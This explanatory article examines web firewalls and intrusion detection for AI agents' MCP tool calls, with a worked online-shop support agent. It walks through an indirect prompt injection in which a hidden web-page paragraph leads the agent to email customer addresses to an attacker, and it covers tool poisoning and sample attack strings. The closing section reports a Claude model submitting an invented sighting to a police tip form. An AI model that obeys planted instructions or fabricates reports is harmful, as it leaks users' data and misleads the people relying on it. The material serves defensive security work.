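# Web application firewalls and intrusion detection for the tool calls of AI agents

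## How tool calls, web firewalls and intrusion detection work

A web application firewall (WAF) reads the requests arriving at a website and blocks or flags those that match known attacks. An intrusion detection system (IDS) looks for signs of attack in network traffic, in a machine's activity or in its logs, and raises an alert when it finds some. An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop until it finishes a task. The structured requests it sends to databases, file systems, websites and email services are called tool calls. WAFs and IDSs are much older than today's AI, but in 2025 and 2026 security vendors and researchers applied them to tool calls. For example, Fortinet's *MCP Protocol* documents a module of the company's FortiWeb firewall that checks agents' messages for validity, authorisation and injection attacks.

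Applying web firewalls to tool calls is a natural idea because a tool call is much like a web request. It names an operation, carries arguments and often travels over HTTP, and a proxy can stop it before it runs. Engineers disagree about whether the proxy should examine the characters in the arguments, their meaning, the sequence of calls across a session, or only whether the agent may make the call.

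### The agent's loop and its messages

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the client, gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The model then writes either a final answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. If the model writes a tool call, the client sends it to the server that hosts the tool, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

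One example will serve throughout. An online shop runs a support agent with three tools:

- `query_orders(sql)` runs a database query over the shop's orders and customers.
- `read_page(url)` fetches a web page and returns its text.
- `send_email(to, body)` sends a message from the shop's address.

A customer asks where order 48213 has got to. The agent queries the database, perhaps reads the courier's tracking page, and emails a reply.

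Many agents make such calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how agents discover and call tools. Its main software kits draw close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project. Under the version that the project released in July 2026, the support agent's first call looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
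  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "query_orders",
    "arguments": {
      "sql": "SELECT status, shipped_on FROM orders WHERE order_id = 48213"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "support-desk",
        "version": "1.0"
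      }
    }
  }
}
```

The format is JSON-RPC, a convention for calling a function on another machine by sending it a short structured text. The `jsonrpc` field gives the version, and the client chooses the `id` so that it can match the response to the request. The `method` field names the operation, such as `tools/call` to invoke a tool or `tools/list` to fetch the catalogue of tools. Inside `params`, `name` identifies the tool and `arguments` holds the values that the model wrote. The `_meta` block must carry the protocol version and the client's capabilities on every request. It may also carry `clientInfo`, the client's name and version, but the protocol does not verify this field, and the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) advises developers not to base any security decision on it.

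The server's response repeats the `id` and adds a `result`. The result contains a `resultType` (normally `complete`), a `content` list with the text, images or other data the tool returned, and an `isError` flag. When the agent calls `read_page`, the web page's text is in `content`.

The July 2026 version removed protocol-level sessions, so each request is independent. It also copies the method and the tool name into HTTP headers, so a proxy can sort calls without reading the body. A server that needs to connect one call with the next has to issue an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument.

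Those headers leave out the tool call's arguments. Gerstenhaber and Johnson, in *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it*, single out the arguments as the most sensitive field because they determine what data leaves and what action the server takes. For example, the support agent would call `query_orders` both to look up one order and to dump the entire customer table, and only the `sql` string would differ.

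### How a web application firewall scores a request

A WAF has two parts, an engine and a set of rules. The best documented open rules are the Core Rule Set (CRS) from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). OWASP also maintains ModSecurity and Coraza, two engines that run the CRS. The engine parses the request, decodes and normalizes its parts, tests them against the rules, adds up points for the matches, and compares the total with a threshold.

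Parsing turns a block of text into named values. Costa and Barnett explain in *ModSecurity Advanced Topic of the Week* that, for JSON, ModSecurity builds each name by joining the names of the enclosing structures with dots. The support agent's query would get a name such as `json.params.arguments.sql`, and every rule that inspects arguments in general would inspect it too.

A firewall that skips this step fails without any visible error. In the forum thread *CrowdSec Appsec doesn't process JSON/XML*, a user of the CrowdSec firewall found that one configuration did not set the Coraza engine to parse JSON. The engine treated the whole body as the name of a single argument with an empty value. No rule examined the real values, and the raw JSON in the name could trigger an SQL injection rule. CrowdSec has since fixed the fault. Costa and Barnett recommend that the firewall also block any request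 it cannot parse, because the application behind it may have a more lenient parser and accept the request.

Next the engine applies transformations to a copy, so the request itself goes on unaltered, as Packt's *Transformation functions* notes. The transformations reduce different spellings of the same content to one form before the engine checks it, which is called canonicalisation. OWASP CRS's *Making Rules* illustrates the need for this with a rule that looks for `<script>`, the opening of a script that an attacker wants to run in someone else's browser. Writing `<sCript>` defeats the rule, so the rule writer adds a conversion to lower case. An extra space before the closing bracket defeats it again, so the rule writer strips spaces. Then the attacker encodes the characters as HTML entities, and the rule writer adds a decoder. The guide describes this as a constant battle and recommends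 listing what to permit wherever possible.

An early CRS rule against SQL injection, which LevelBlue reproduces, shows transformation and matching together. Its pattern is a regular expression:

`\bunion\b.{1,100}?\bselect\b`

The pattern matches the word "union", then any 1 to 100 characters, then the word "select". Attackers use these two SQL keywords to add their own query to one the application already meant to run. Because the pattern is in lower case, an attacker might try to evade it by writing the keywords in capitals, or might separate them by more than 100 characters with a long comment that the database ignores. The engine therefore decodes web encodings, converts the text to lower case, replaces comments and shortens runs of white space before testing the pattern. A fixed pattern that marks a known kind of attack is called a signature.

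Each match adds points to a running total, which CRS calls the anomaly score, rather than blocking the request immediately. OWASP CRS's *CRS Documentation* gives the default points as 5 for a critical match, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice. After all the request rules have run, the firewall denies the request if the total has reached the inbound threshold, which is 5 by default. One critical match is therefore enough to block a request, as is a warning plus a notice (3 + 2), but a single warning is not.

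Here is a real score. OWASP CRS's *Using the CRS Sandbox*, the guide to a public test server, sends a web request with the parameter `file=/etc/passwd`, the path of the file that lists user accounts on a Unix machine. Two rules match:

- Rule 930120, an attempt to reach an operating system file: 5 points.
- Rule 932160, Unix shell code: 5 points.

The total is 10, twice the threshold, so the firewall blocks the request. If someone got the support agent to call `read_page` with the address `file:///etc/passwd`, the argument would contain the same string, and a firewall that had parsed the JSON should give it the same 10 points. CRS needs little adaptation for this sort of tool call.

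An operator also chooses a paranoia level from 1 to 4, which determines how many rules run. Each level adds rules to those of the level below. Level 1 should hardly ever produce a false alarm. OWASP CRS suggests level 2 for sites that handle real user data and level 3 for something like online banking. At level 4 the rules catch almost every attack but also flag a lot of legitimate traffic, so the operator has to write exceptions for it. The threshold is set separately, and OWASP CRS advises leaving it at 5 whatever the paranoia level, because some attacks trigger only one rule and could never reach a higher total.

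The engine also runs rules over the response headers and body. It keeps a separate score for the response and withholds it at 4 points, so a single match at the error level is enough. For a tool server, these rules cover the tool's result. OWASP CRS justifies them by the harm from leaked information and from web shells, which are control programs that an intruder leaves on a server. Neither category includes text that addresses a language model. Response rules also let an attacker make the firewall withhold a whole page from every visitor by posting a comment that contains a matching string.

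### Signatures, anomalies and the decision to block

Intrusion detection systems can monitor more than the requests to one application. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), published by the US standards institute NIST, divides these products into four classes: network-based, wireless, network behaviour analysis and host-based. A network sensor near the shop's database server would monitor the agent's calls as they crossed the network, while a host sensor on that server would show which files and programs the calls accessed.

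Many of these systems use signatures, much as a WAF does. Portland State University's *Suricata IDS/IPS*, course notes on a widely used open-source engine, breaks a rule into an action, a protocol, a source, a direction, a destination and a list of conditions. One rule in the notes is meant to detect malware reporting back to its controller. It matches web requests that lack three headers browsers normally send and that do not identify themselves as coming from a browser, and it raises an alert only when one machine sends five of them within 300 seconds. The rule can therefore detect a pattern across several requests, whereas CRS adds up points within a single request and response.

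In anomaly detection, the operator describes normal behaviour, or has software learn it from past records, and the system flags whatever departs from it. Suppose the support agent usually runs one to three queries per ticket, each returning a handful of rows, and emails only the customer who opened the ticket. The system would flag a query that returns 40,000 rows, or an email to an address that appears nowhere in the ticket, even if nobody had seen that attack before. It would also flag the yearly stocktake, which is unusual but harmless. Despite its name, the CRS anomaly score is not an example of this method, because its points come from signatures.

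Whatever the detection method, the operator has to decide where to place the detector. A passive IDS reads a copy of the traffic and raises alerts without stopping anything. An inline system, usually called an intrusion prevention system, sits in the traffic's path and can drop what it flags. Suricata can run either way. A rule with the action `drop` stops the packet when the engine is inline and only produces an alert when it is passive. WAFs also let the operator choose between blocking and logging. Microsoft's Azure WAF uses the CRS scores, and when a request reaches 5 points, it blocks the request in prevention mode and only logs it in detection mode.

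Inline systems can prevent harm, but a wrong rule cuts off legitimate users, so the Portland State notes tell students to try every new rule as an alert first. An inline engine that falls behind the traffic either lets packets through uninspected or drops them, and the notes call dropping them "correct for security, catastrophic for availability". The delay in a passive system is as much of a problem for the shop, because an email full of customer addresses has already gone by the time a person reads the alert.

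### What changes when an agent makes the request

Someone who attacks a website is typically a stranger, so a firewall can turn strangers away with little loss. The support agent is an insider that holds the shop's own credentials, has permission to use all three tools, and makes every call from the expected machine. Checking who sent a call does not help much, because the support agent sends both the good calls and the bad ones. Gerstenhaber and Johnson point out that companies set their permissions with human staff in mind and counted on human judgement and human speed as limits. An engineer who sees a strange result usually stops to think, but an agent can turn one plausible mistake into thousands of wrong actions before anybody notices.

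Tool calls also differ from web forms in that some of their arguments are meant to contain code, as the `sql` argument of `query_orders` is. On an ordinary web form, a field for an order number should contain digits, so SQL keywords in it are strong evidence that somebody is trying to pass off code as data. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) includes a tool like `query_orders` among its examples, named `execute_sql`, which takes the query as a text argument. If the support agent looks for a customer's purchases in both the current and the archived orders, it may well join the two searches with "UNION SELECT", and the old CRS pattern matches that harmless query just as it would match an attack.

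Prose causes the same kind of trouble. In the forum thread *ModSecurity + CRS 4.19.0 blocking JSON POST*, a user of BunkerWeb, a web server package that includes ModSecurity and CRS, reported that a plain-language field beginning with "Make" had triggered a command injection rule, presumably because `make` is also a Unix command. The `body` of `send_email` can hold anything a person might write in an email. If the shop sold server hosting, a reply telling a customer to check `/etc/passwd` would contain the string that scored 10 points above.

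The largest change concerns the attacker, who may never contact the shop's systems at all. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, with the aim of making the agent act for the attacker. Against the support agent it could go as follows:

1. The attacker opens a ticket about a damaged parcel and links to a web page with photographs. The page also contains a paragraph, white text on a white background, that tells any AI assistant to collect the addresses of the last 500 customers and email them to a "verification" account.
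2. The agent calls `read_page` with the link. Nothing about this request is suspicious.
3. The text of the page, hidden paragraph included, comes back in the `content` field, and the client appends it to what the model reads. The shop's instructions and the attacker's now sit in one stream of text, and the model has no dependable way to tell which of them carry authority.
4. If the model complies, it calls `query_orders` with `SELECT email FROM customers ORDER BY created_at DESC LIMIT 500`.
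5. It then calls `send_email` with the attacker's address in `to` and the list in `body`.

All three calls are well-formed, and the agent has permission for each of them. The SQL is valid and only reads a table that the tool is meant to read. The attacker's own words appear only in the result of step 2, so a filter that inspects only requests misses them. The model writes the requests, and they look the same whether it is serving the customer or the attacker. Any evidence of an attack is in the page's text, the unfamiliar recipient, or the combination of the three calls.

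Tool poisoning puts the attacker's instructions in the description or schema of a tool. Say the shop adds a currency converter from an outside supplier. Its description says that the tool converts prices, but also tells the model to add a certain second recipient to every email it sends. The client passes tool descriptions to the model so that it can choose among the tools, so this instruction reaches the model even if no customer asks about currencies and the converter never runs. The only call that reveals the attack is an otherwise ordinary `send_email` with an extra recipient.

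To catch the poisoned description itself, a filter has to read the responses to `tools/list` as well as the tool calls. It has to keep checking them because MCP allows a server to change its list of tools and notify clients when it does, so a description that the shop approved on Monday may be worded differently on Friday. The specification requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how the tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. The same caution makes sense for descriptions. The specification also recommends that a person be able to refuse any call, and that clients show the user the arguments before sending them, to prevent data leaks. At the shop, an employee would have to read every query and email, so the agent would save little work.

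### How researchers measure a detector

Studies of these filters report a few standard figures, and all but one come from the same four counts. Suppose the support agent and its fellow agents make 10,000 tool calls, of which 100 belong to attacks, and a detector sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless calls | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
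| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. Even with high recall and a low false positive rate, this detector raises more than two false alarms for every attack it catches. Precision depends on how common attacks are in the traffic, so precision measured on a test set that is half attacks does not carry over to a shop where attacks are rare.

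Many detectors give each item a score and leave the threshold to the operator, as CRS does. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless item. For example, if three attacks score 9, 7 and 3, and two harmless calls score 5 and 2, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that would produce more alarms than an operator could handle. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore differ widely in how many attacks they catch at a false positive rate that is acceptable in practice.

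## The case for pattern rules on tool-call arguments

An attacker has many more ways to persuade a model than to write a working command. A tool that runs shell commands needs the command in its arguments, and a tool that opens files needs the path. Supporters of pattern rules therefore check the arguments for the same strings that web firewalls have long looked for, regardless of what led the model to write them.

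The flaws reported in MCP software support this view well. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) reviews entries about MCP in the CVE database, the public register of software flaws, up to February 2026. It covers 24 of the 119 entries found, after discarding duplicates, incomplete entries and the many that concerned other things called MCP. Seven were command injection, five were path traversal (reaching a file outside the permitted folder) and four were remote code execution. These three families make up two thirds of the total, and web firewalls already have rules for all of them. In 18 of the 24 cases, the software passed outside input to a shell, a file path, a code generator or a parser without checking it properly.

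Anthropic's official server for the version-control program Git had one of these flaws. Until a fix in December 2025, it passed the arguments of tools such as `git_diff` straight to the command line. He and colleagues give a sample attack in which the argument starts with `--output=;` and continues with a `curl` command that sends the contents of `/etc/passwd` to the attacker's site. Prompt injection could lead a model to write that argument. This delivery method is new, but the semicolon, the `curl` command and the file path all appear in older attacks. The path is the same string that scored 10 points in the Core Rule Set.

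Twenty-four flaws are a small sample, and 13 of them were in clients or development kits, where attacks don't always arrive through a tool's arguments. A register of software flaws also leaves out attacks like the theft of the shop's customer addresses, in which every tool works as its developer intended. The sample therefore shows that the old attacks still work on new tools, but not what share of attacks on agents they make up.

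Rules are also fast. *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter with three stages: patterns, a trained classifier and a language model. The pattern stage took 1.79 milliseconds, whereas GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, took 788 milliseconds working alone. For a ticket with three tool calls, the patterns would add about 5 milliseconds and GPT-4o-mini about 2.4 seconds. The patterns flagged only 38.9% of the attacks, compared with 97.0% for GPT-4o-mini, but 97.7% of the items they flagged were attacks. The published percentages imply about 4 false alarms among 621 harmless items.

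A pattern rule gives the same verdict on the same call every time, and the system can log which rule matched. If the rule was wrong, an engineer can read it, correct it and rerun the tests the same afternoon. Rules also need little to run. A plugin for ADK, Google's kit for building agents, checks every tool call against a public rule set without a model, a network connection or an API key. A language model that judges tool calls has to read the attacker's text and might follow instructions in it, whereas a regular expression only checks the text for a pattern.

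### Suspicious patterns and their harmless look-alikes

Most of the patterns below come from two papers. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the default lists of a filter that sits between an agent and its tools, and Xing and colleagues publish some of MCP-Guard's expressions. The harmless examples are what an online shop's agent might send or receive.

| What the rule checks | Suspicious pattern | Harmless look-alike |
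|---|---|---|
| SQL syntax in a query | `OR` or `AND`, followed later by `=` | `WHERE customer_id = 77 AND status = 'shipped'` |
| Shell syntax in any text | `rm -rf`, `curl`, `bash`, `$(...)` | A product search for "curl cream" |
| Path traversal | `../` | `reports/../invoices/48213.pdf`, which stays in the shop's folder |
| Sensitive file paths | `.ssh/`, `.env`, any name containing "secret" | `secret-santa-gifts.csv` |
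| Credential formats | `AKIA` and 16 capitals or digits (an AWS key), `ghp_` (a GitHub token) | A payment key that the provider intends for public web pages |
| Unknown destinations | Link shorteners, paste sites, private network addresses | A courier's shortened tracking link |
| Encoded blobs | Base64 text piped to a command, hexadecimal escapes | A product photo that the email tool encodes in Base64 |
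| Oversized arguments | Text above a set length | The full returns policy |
| Changed tool schemas | A description that differs from the approved one | The supplier corrects a typing error |

The first row is one of MCP-Guard's SQL expressions, and it matches almost any query with two conditions. Xing and colleagues report 95.9% precision for the SQL detector, but their harmless test items were tool descriptions, which seldom contain SQL. That figure is therefore weak evidence of the detector's precision on a tool like `query_orders`, which constantly receives SQL.

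Path rules can both miss attacks and block legitimate calls. The Git server that He and colleagues describe had a second flaw, which let a caller leave the permitted repository with the argument `../another-repo/.git`. A rule against `../` stops that, but an attacker can encode the dots differently or give an absolute path, which needs no dots. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of MCP servers that expose files they should not, found a `git_add` tool that passes the `files` argument to Git without checking that the files are inside the repository. A better rule resolves the final path before comparing it with the permitted folder. He and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and add that the check must use the same form of the path that the tool will use.

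Patterns work better for credentials than for anything else in the table, because many providers give their keys a fixed prefix and length that rarely appear in ordinary text by accident. When a call contains a key, ClawGuard, by Zhao and colleagues, replaces the key with a placeholder and lets the call continue, so a mistaken match does less harm than blocking the call would. It also replaces keys beginning `pk_live_`, which Stripe intends its customers to publish. Keys without a prefix are harder to recognize. An AWS secret key, for example, is 40 characters long, the same length as a Git commit identifier.

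Encoded text needs different treatment because it can hide the pattern the filter is meant to match. ClawGuard first scores each shell command for signs of disguise, such as hexadecimal escapes, empty quotation marks and needless backslashes. It then removes the quotation marks and backslashes and expands simple variables, so its rules can test a plainer form of the command. It sends commands with a medium or high score to a person, so it can stop a disguised command without fully decoding it.

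Checking for changed tool schemas is pattern matching only in a loose sense. The filter stores a fingerprint of each tool description when the shop approves it and compares later descriptions with that fingerprint. The comparison detects any change, even to a comma, but doesn't show whether the change is a correction or an attack. Security researchers call the attack a rug pull when a supplier changes a well-behaved tool after people have come to trust it. MCP-Scan, one of the tools that *MCP-DPT* (2026) surveys, checks for rug pulls and poisoned descriptions before an agent runs.

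Digital signatures could show who made the change. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes a proposed extension to MCP under which suppliers sign their tools' configurations. Suppliers and makers of agent software would all have to adopt the extension and manage keys. A valid signature also gives no protection if the supplier is the attacker.

### MCP Guardian

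Kumar, Girdhar and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Guardian*, built about the simplest firewall for tool calls one could make. It is a Python class that replaces the function through which an MCP server invokes its tools, so the developer adds a few lines and leaves the tools alone. Each call goes through these steps:

1. MCP Guardian looks for a valid access token and refuses the call if there is none. An operator can tie a token to certain tools.
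2. It counts the token's recent calls. Past a limit, such as five a minute, it returns the error "429 Too Many Requests".
3. It tests the arguments against a short list of regular expressions for SQL injection, `<script>` tags, destructive commands and references to sensitive files.
4. If the call passes, MCP Guardian forwards it to the tool, logs the response and returns it to the agent.

The fourth step logs the response without scanning it. If the support agent fetched the attacker's page, MCP Guardian would log the hidden paragraph and pass it to the model.

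Kumar and colleagues measured the delay by putting MCP Guardian in front of a small weather server on an eight-core virtual machine. The median call time rose from 25.1 to 28.9 milliseconds, and the 95th percentile (the time that only one call in twenty exceeds) rose from 32.4 to 36.7. The extra 3.8 milliseconds adds 15% to a very quick call, but it is negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes to decide on a call.

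The security test covered a few scenarios. A user tried to pass `rm -rf /` to a file tool, and the expression `rm\s+-rf` matched it. A client called the weather tool 100 times in quick succession, and MCP Guardian refused every call past the limit of five. Calls with a missing or false token failed. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the system "effectively blocks common threats", but each scenario tested a rule only against the behavior it was written to block. They did not run a set of harmless calls through the expressions, and they report no false positive rate. They acknowledge that a curated rule set would probably raise fewer false alarms, and that MCP Guardian cannot fully protect against malicious code inside a tool.

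Even the rate limit can block legitimate calls. The support agent makes three calls for a typical ticket, so if two customers wrote in at the same time, a limit of five calls a minute would make the reply to the second customer fail.

### FortiWeb and ClawGuard

FortiWeb's MCP module is a commercial product based on the same idea. It acts as a proxy between the client and the tool server and runs three checks. The first applies signatures to the method, the tool's name and, according to Fortinet, the names and values of the arguments. The second looks for poisoning in tool descriptions, parameters and prompts, which MCP Guardian does not attempt. The third compares each message with the official MCP schema for its version. This catches malformed messages, but the schema does not restrict the contents of `arguments`, so an SQL query that empties a table would pass the third check.

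MCP servers can send a long answer in pieces over one open connection. Fortinet's FortiWeb firewall parses and checks each piece as it arrives, because waiting for the last one would delay the whole answer. Operators can also cap message size at up to about 4 megabytes, but the cap applies only to responses, so they need another rule to catch oversized arguments in requests.

By default, Fortinet alerts on a match and lets the traffic continue. Its poisoning and schema checks stay off until the operator enables them.

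Operators can exempt a tool by name if it keeps triggering false alarms. The exemption still applies when the tool's description changes, so a supplier whose clumsy wording caused the false alarms could later add malicious instructions to the description undetected.

ClawGuard can allow a tool call, block it, or ask a person to approve it. It extracts the tool or shell command, the file paths and the network destinations from each call, and compares each with a block list and an allow list. It blocks the call if any item is on the block list, even if the allow list matches as well. It allows the call if every item is on the allow list. Otherwise it asks a person, and the call fails if nobody approves it in time.

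The operator sets the permanent rules, such as no access to `.ssh/`. Before reading any outside content, the model also proposes rules for each task based on the user's request, and the user confirms them. For a question about a parcel, it might propose allowing `query_orders`, `send_email` and the courier's website, so opening a link to any other site would require a person's approval.

Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models on an agent framework called OpenClaw. It raised the average share of attacks that failed from 62.1% to 89.5% on MCPTox, a set of attacks through poisoned tool descriptions, and from 75.9% to 94.2% on a second set of MCP attacks. It could add less protection against instructions planted in web pages and documents, because the unprotected models already resisted at least 92.8% of those. These gains are not due to the block lists alone, since allow lists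 restrict an agent whatever its arguments look like.

In those security tests of ClawGuard, the researchers refused every request for approval. Under the same policy, the agents kept 87.4% of their usual success on ordinary tasks and 78.5% on web tasks. Success rose to 95.1% of the usual level when the researchers allowed up to three approvals per task, but they did not measure security in that setting, where a hurried person might approve an attack. The best security and usability figures therefore come from different approval settings.

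The paper's worked example also shows how easily a block list can block a legitimate request. A user asks for a summary of some posts on pastebin.com. The default list blocks that site because thieves leave stolen data there, and no task rule may override the default list. Under the rules as written, the fetch should fail, but in the example it goes ahead.

Zhao and colleagues also describe six attacks that ClawGuard failed to stop, which came from skill files, the packs of instructions that users add to an agent. With ClawGuard in place, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every skill-file attack, but the other four models did not. One attack told the agent to give high scores to websites about sustainable energy without reviewing them. The agent then wrote a biased review without making any suspicious tool call that a rule could match.

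### The format of an Agent Threat Rule

Most of these filters keep their rules in their own format. Agent Threat Rules (ATR) is an open project that aims to provide a shared format for agents, as Sigma did for security logs and YARA for malware. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* reports that the collection has more than 400 rules and that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Cisco AI Defense both include them.

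Each rule is a short text file. A private rule for the shop could look like this:

```yaml
id: SHOP-2026-00001
title: Unix account file named in a tool call
status: experimental
maturity: experimental
severity: high
schema_version: "0.1"
scan_target: mcp_exchange
description: Flags arguments that name the list of user accounts.
detection:
  condition: any
  conditions:
    - field: tool_args
      operator: regex
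      value: '(?i)/etc/passwd\b'
test_cases:
  true_positives:
    - input: "file:///etc/passwd"
      expected: triggered
  true_negatives:
    - input: "https://courier.example/track/48213"
      expected: not_triggered
```

The `scan_target` line limits the rule to MCP messages, and the `detection` block specifies the field, the type of comparison and the pattern. With `condition: any`, a single matching condition triggers the rule. The project's documentation, on Socket's *agent-threat-rules* page, requires an engine to report the rule's identifier and severity with every match, so whoever investigates an alert can find the line that caused it. An earlier version, on Pkg Stats' *@panguard-ai/atr* page, also lets a rule include known false positives and a response, such as blocking the input or raising an alert.

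The `test_cases` are the most useful part of the format. Every rule must include at least one example that triggers it and one that does not, and a rule with `stable` maturity needs five of each. A single command in *pyATR*, the project's Python engine on PyPI, runs them all and reports an error if any fails, so a team could check its rules automatically after every edit.

If the shop adds the harmless email about `/etc/passwd` to the `true_negatives`, the rule fails its own test and its author has to narrow it. InnerWarden's *ATR*, a small Rust version of the project, offers four fields: `user_input`, `tool_args`, `tool_response`, and `content`, which covers all of them. None of these separates the `url` of `read_page` from the `body` of `send_email`, though a string that is alarming in the URL is harmless in the email body.

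Passing the tests proves only that a rule handles its own examples. Adam Lin, who maintains ATR, told Help Net Security that in some evaluations the full collection caught none of the attacks, even though every rule had passed its tests. The Python engine also cannot match a sequence of calls.

### Blocking one known flaw

A signature works best when an attack has to take one particular form. A flaw in MCPJam inspector, a program for developing and testing MCP servers, allowed such an attack. According to MITRE's *REC in MCPJam inspector due to HTTP Endpoint exposes* (2026), versions up to 1.4.2 didn't check who sent a web request, so an attacker could send one that made the program install an MCP server and run the attacker's code. The program also accepted connections from other machines by default. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

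Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-3321 · Unknown · Mcpjam Inspector* (2026) traces the attack to one address, `/api/mcp/connect`, and two fields, `command` and `args`. GitLab's *CVE-2026-23744* (2026) notes that the victim does not have to click on anything. A firewall rule can match outside requests to that address that carry those fields. Outsiders have no legitimate reason to send such requests, so the rule would match almost no harmless traffic, which is rare for a pattern rule.

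Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026) switched a rule for this flaw from logging to blocking on 7 April. Engineers call it virtual patching when a firewall stops an attack while the software behind it is still vulnerable. MITRE's record of the flaw, dated 16 January, already listed a corrected version. The blocking rule came 81 days later, to help people who had not updated. It protects only copies whose traffic passes through Cloudflare, and many developers run such a program on their own computers.

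Rules can arrive faster than that. On 7 May 2026, Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its library for building agents. Four days later, a Microsoft coding agent submitted test cases that assumed ATR could detect the attacks, and the ATR project released two new rules a little over two hours later. According to the project's documentation on Socket, the rules matched two of the four test cases.

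Cloudflare's April release also included general rules, but it left many of them disabled by default. The new rule against command execution blocks matches in the web address. The versions for headers and the request body are disabled, as are all seven new SQL injection rules. Tool arguments travel in the body, so the general rules that would inspect them are off unless a customer turns them on. Cloudflare gives no reason, but the most likely one is false alarms.

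The inspector flaw is also the case that least resembles an agent at work, because no model has to write a tool call. A stranger sends a forbidden request to an exposed program, as in any attack on a website.

### Six rules for the support agent

The shop could start with a small rule set for its three tools:

| Rule | Argument | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Union | `sql` | "union" followed within 100 characters by "select" |
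| Write | `sql` | The words "drop", "delete", "update" and "insert" |
| Address | `url` | Anything but `http` and `https`, and private network addresses |
| File | All | `/etc/passwd`, `.ssh/` and `.env` |
| Key | All | `AKIA` followed by 16 capitals or digits |
| Length | `body` | More than 20,000 characters |

Here is what the rules do with ten calls, chosen to show their range rather than to estimate any rate:

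| Call | Purpose | Matching rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `query_orders`: the status of order 48213 | Harmless | None | Passed |
| `query_orders`: `DELETE FROM orders` | Attack | Write | Caught |
| `read_page`: `file:///etc/passwd` | Attack | Address, File | Caught |
| `send_email`: an AWS access key in the body | Attack | Key | Caught |
| `read_page`: the page with the hidden paragraph | Attack | None | Missed |
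| `query_orders`: the last 500 customers' addresses | Attack | None | Missed |
| `send_email`: those addresses, to the attacker | Attack | None | Missed |
| `query_orders`: current and archived orders, joined by `UNION SELECT` | Harmless | Union | Wrongly blocked |
| `query_orders`: a search for "drop-leaf table" | Harmless | Write | Wrongly blocked |
| `send_email`: advice to put a licence key in the `.env` file | Harmless | File | Wrongly blocked |

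The shop can fix all three wrong blocks. The File rule should not apply to `body`. Removing it there would lose almost no protection, because an email that leaked a stolen file would contain the file's contents but probably not its name. For the Write rule, an SQL parser can distinguish a `DROP` command from the same word inside a quoted search term.

The shop should remove the Union rule. On a website, attackers need `UNION SELECT` because they can only add to the developer's query. `query_orders` accepts a whole query, so anyone who controls the agent can query the customers' addresses directly, as the attacker does here. The rule would become useful again if the shop replaced `query_orders` with a tool that accepts only an order number, since legitimate arguments would then contain no SQL.

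The missed calls are harder to fix. Five hundred addresses at about 25 characters each come to 12,500 characters, so a limit of 10,000 would have stopped the email. But it would also stop a returns policy of 15,000 characters, and the attacker could get under it by asking for 300 addresses. A rule on the `to` argument would be no better, because the attacker and the customer may use the same webmail provider. The email is suspicious because its recipient has nothing to do with the ticket, but the rules can't detect this because they inspect only the call's arguments, which don't include the ticket.

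## The case for filters that read meaning

The three calls that the shop's rules missed contain no attack syntax. Even the email to the attacker looks much like one the shop might send its courier before a busy weekend, but a person who read it together with the ticket would notice at once that something was wrong. Some engineers therefore want a filter that reads the text for its meaning, as that person would.

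An agent can make a harmful call in ordinary words even without an attacker. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It wrote in the tip form that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page described no suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

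A signature would have nothing to match in the false murder tip that an Anthropic AI model submitted, because the tip consisted of polite sentences in a form that asks for them. The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the investigators. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, officials did not explain why it was marked as spam, so the case is not evidence that a text filter works. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

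It is harder to say which semantic filter would have stopped the tip. Anthropic's instructions barred logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but they did not forbid the model from submitting forms. A filter that checks only whether a call fits the agent's task could have let the tip through, since filling in a form is a reasonable example task. To block it, the filter would have had to detect that the model had invented a sighting, or that example submissions should not be sent to a murder inquiry.

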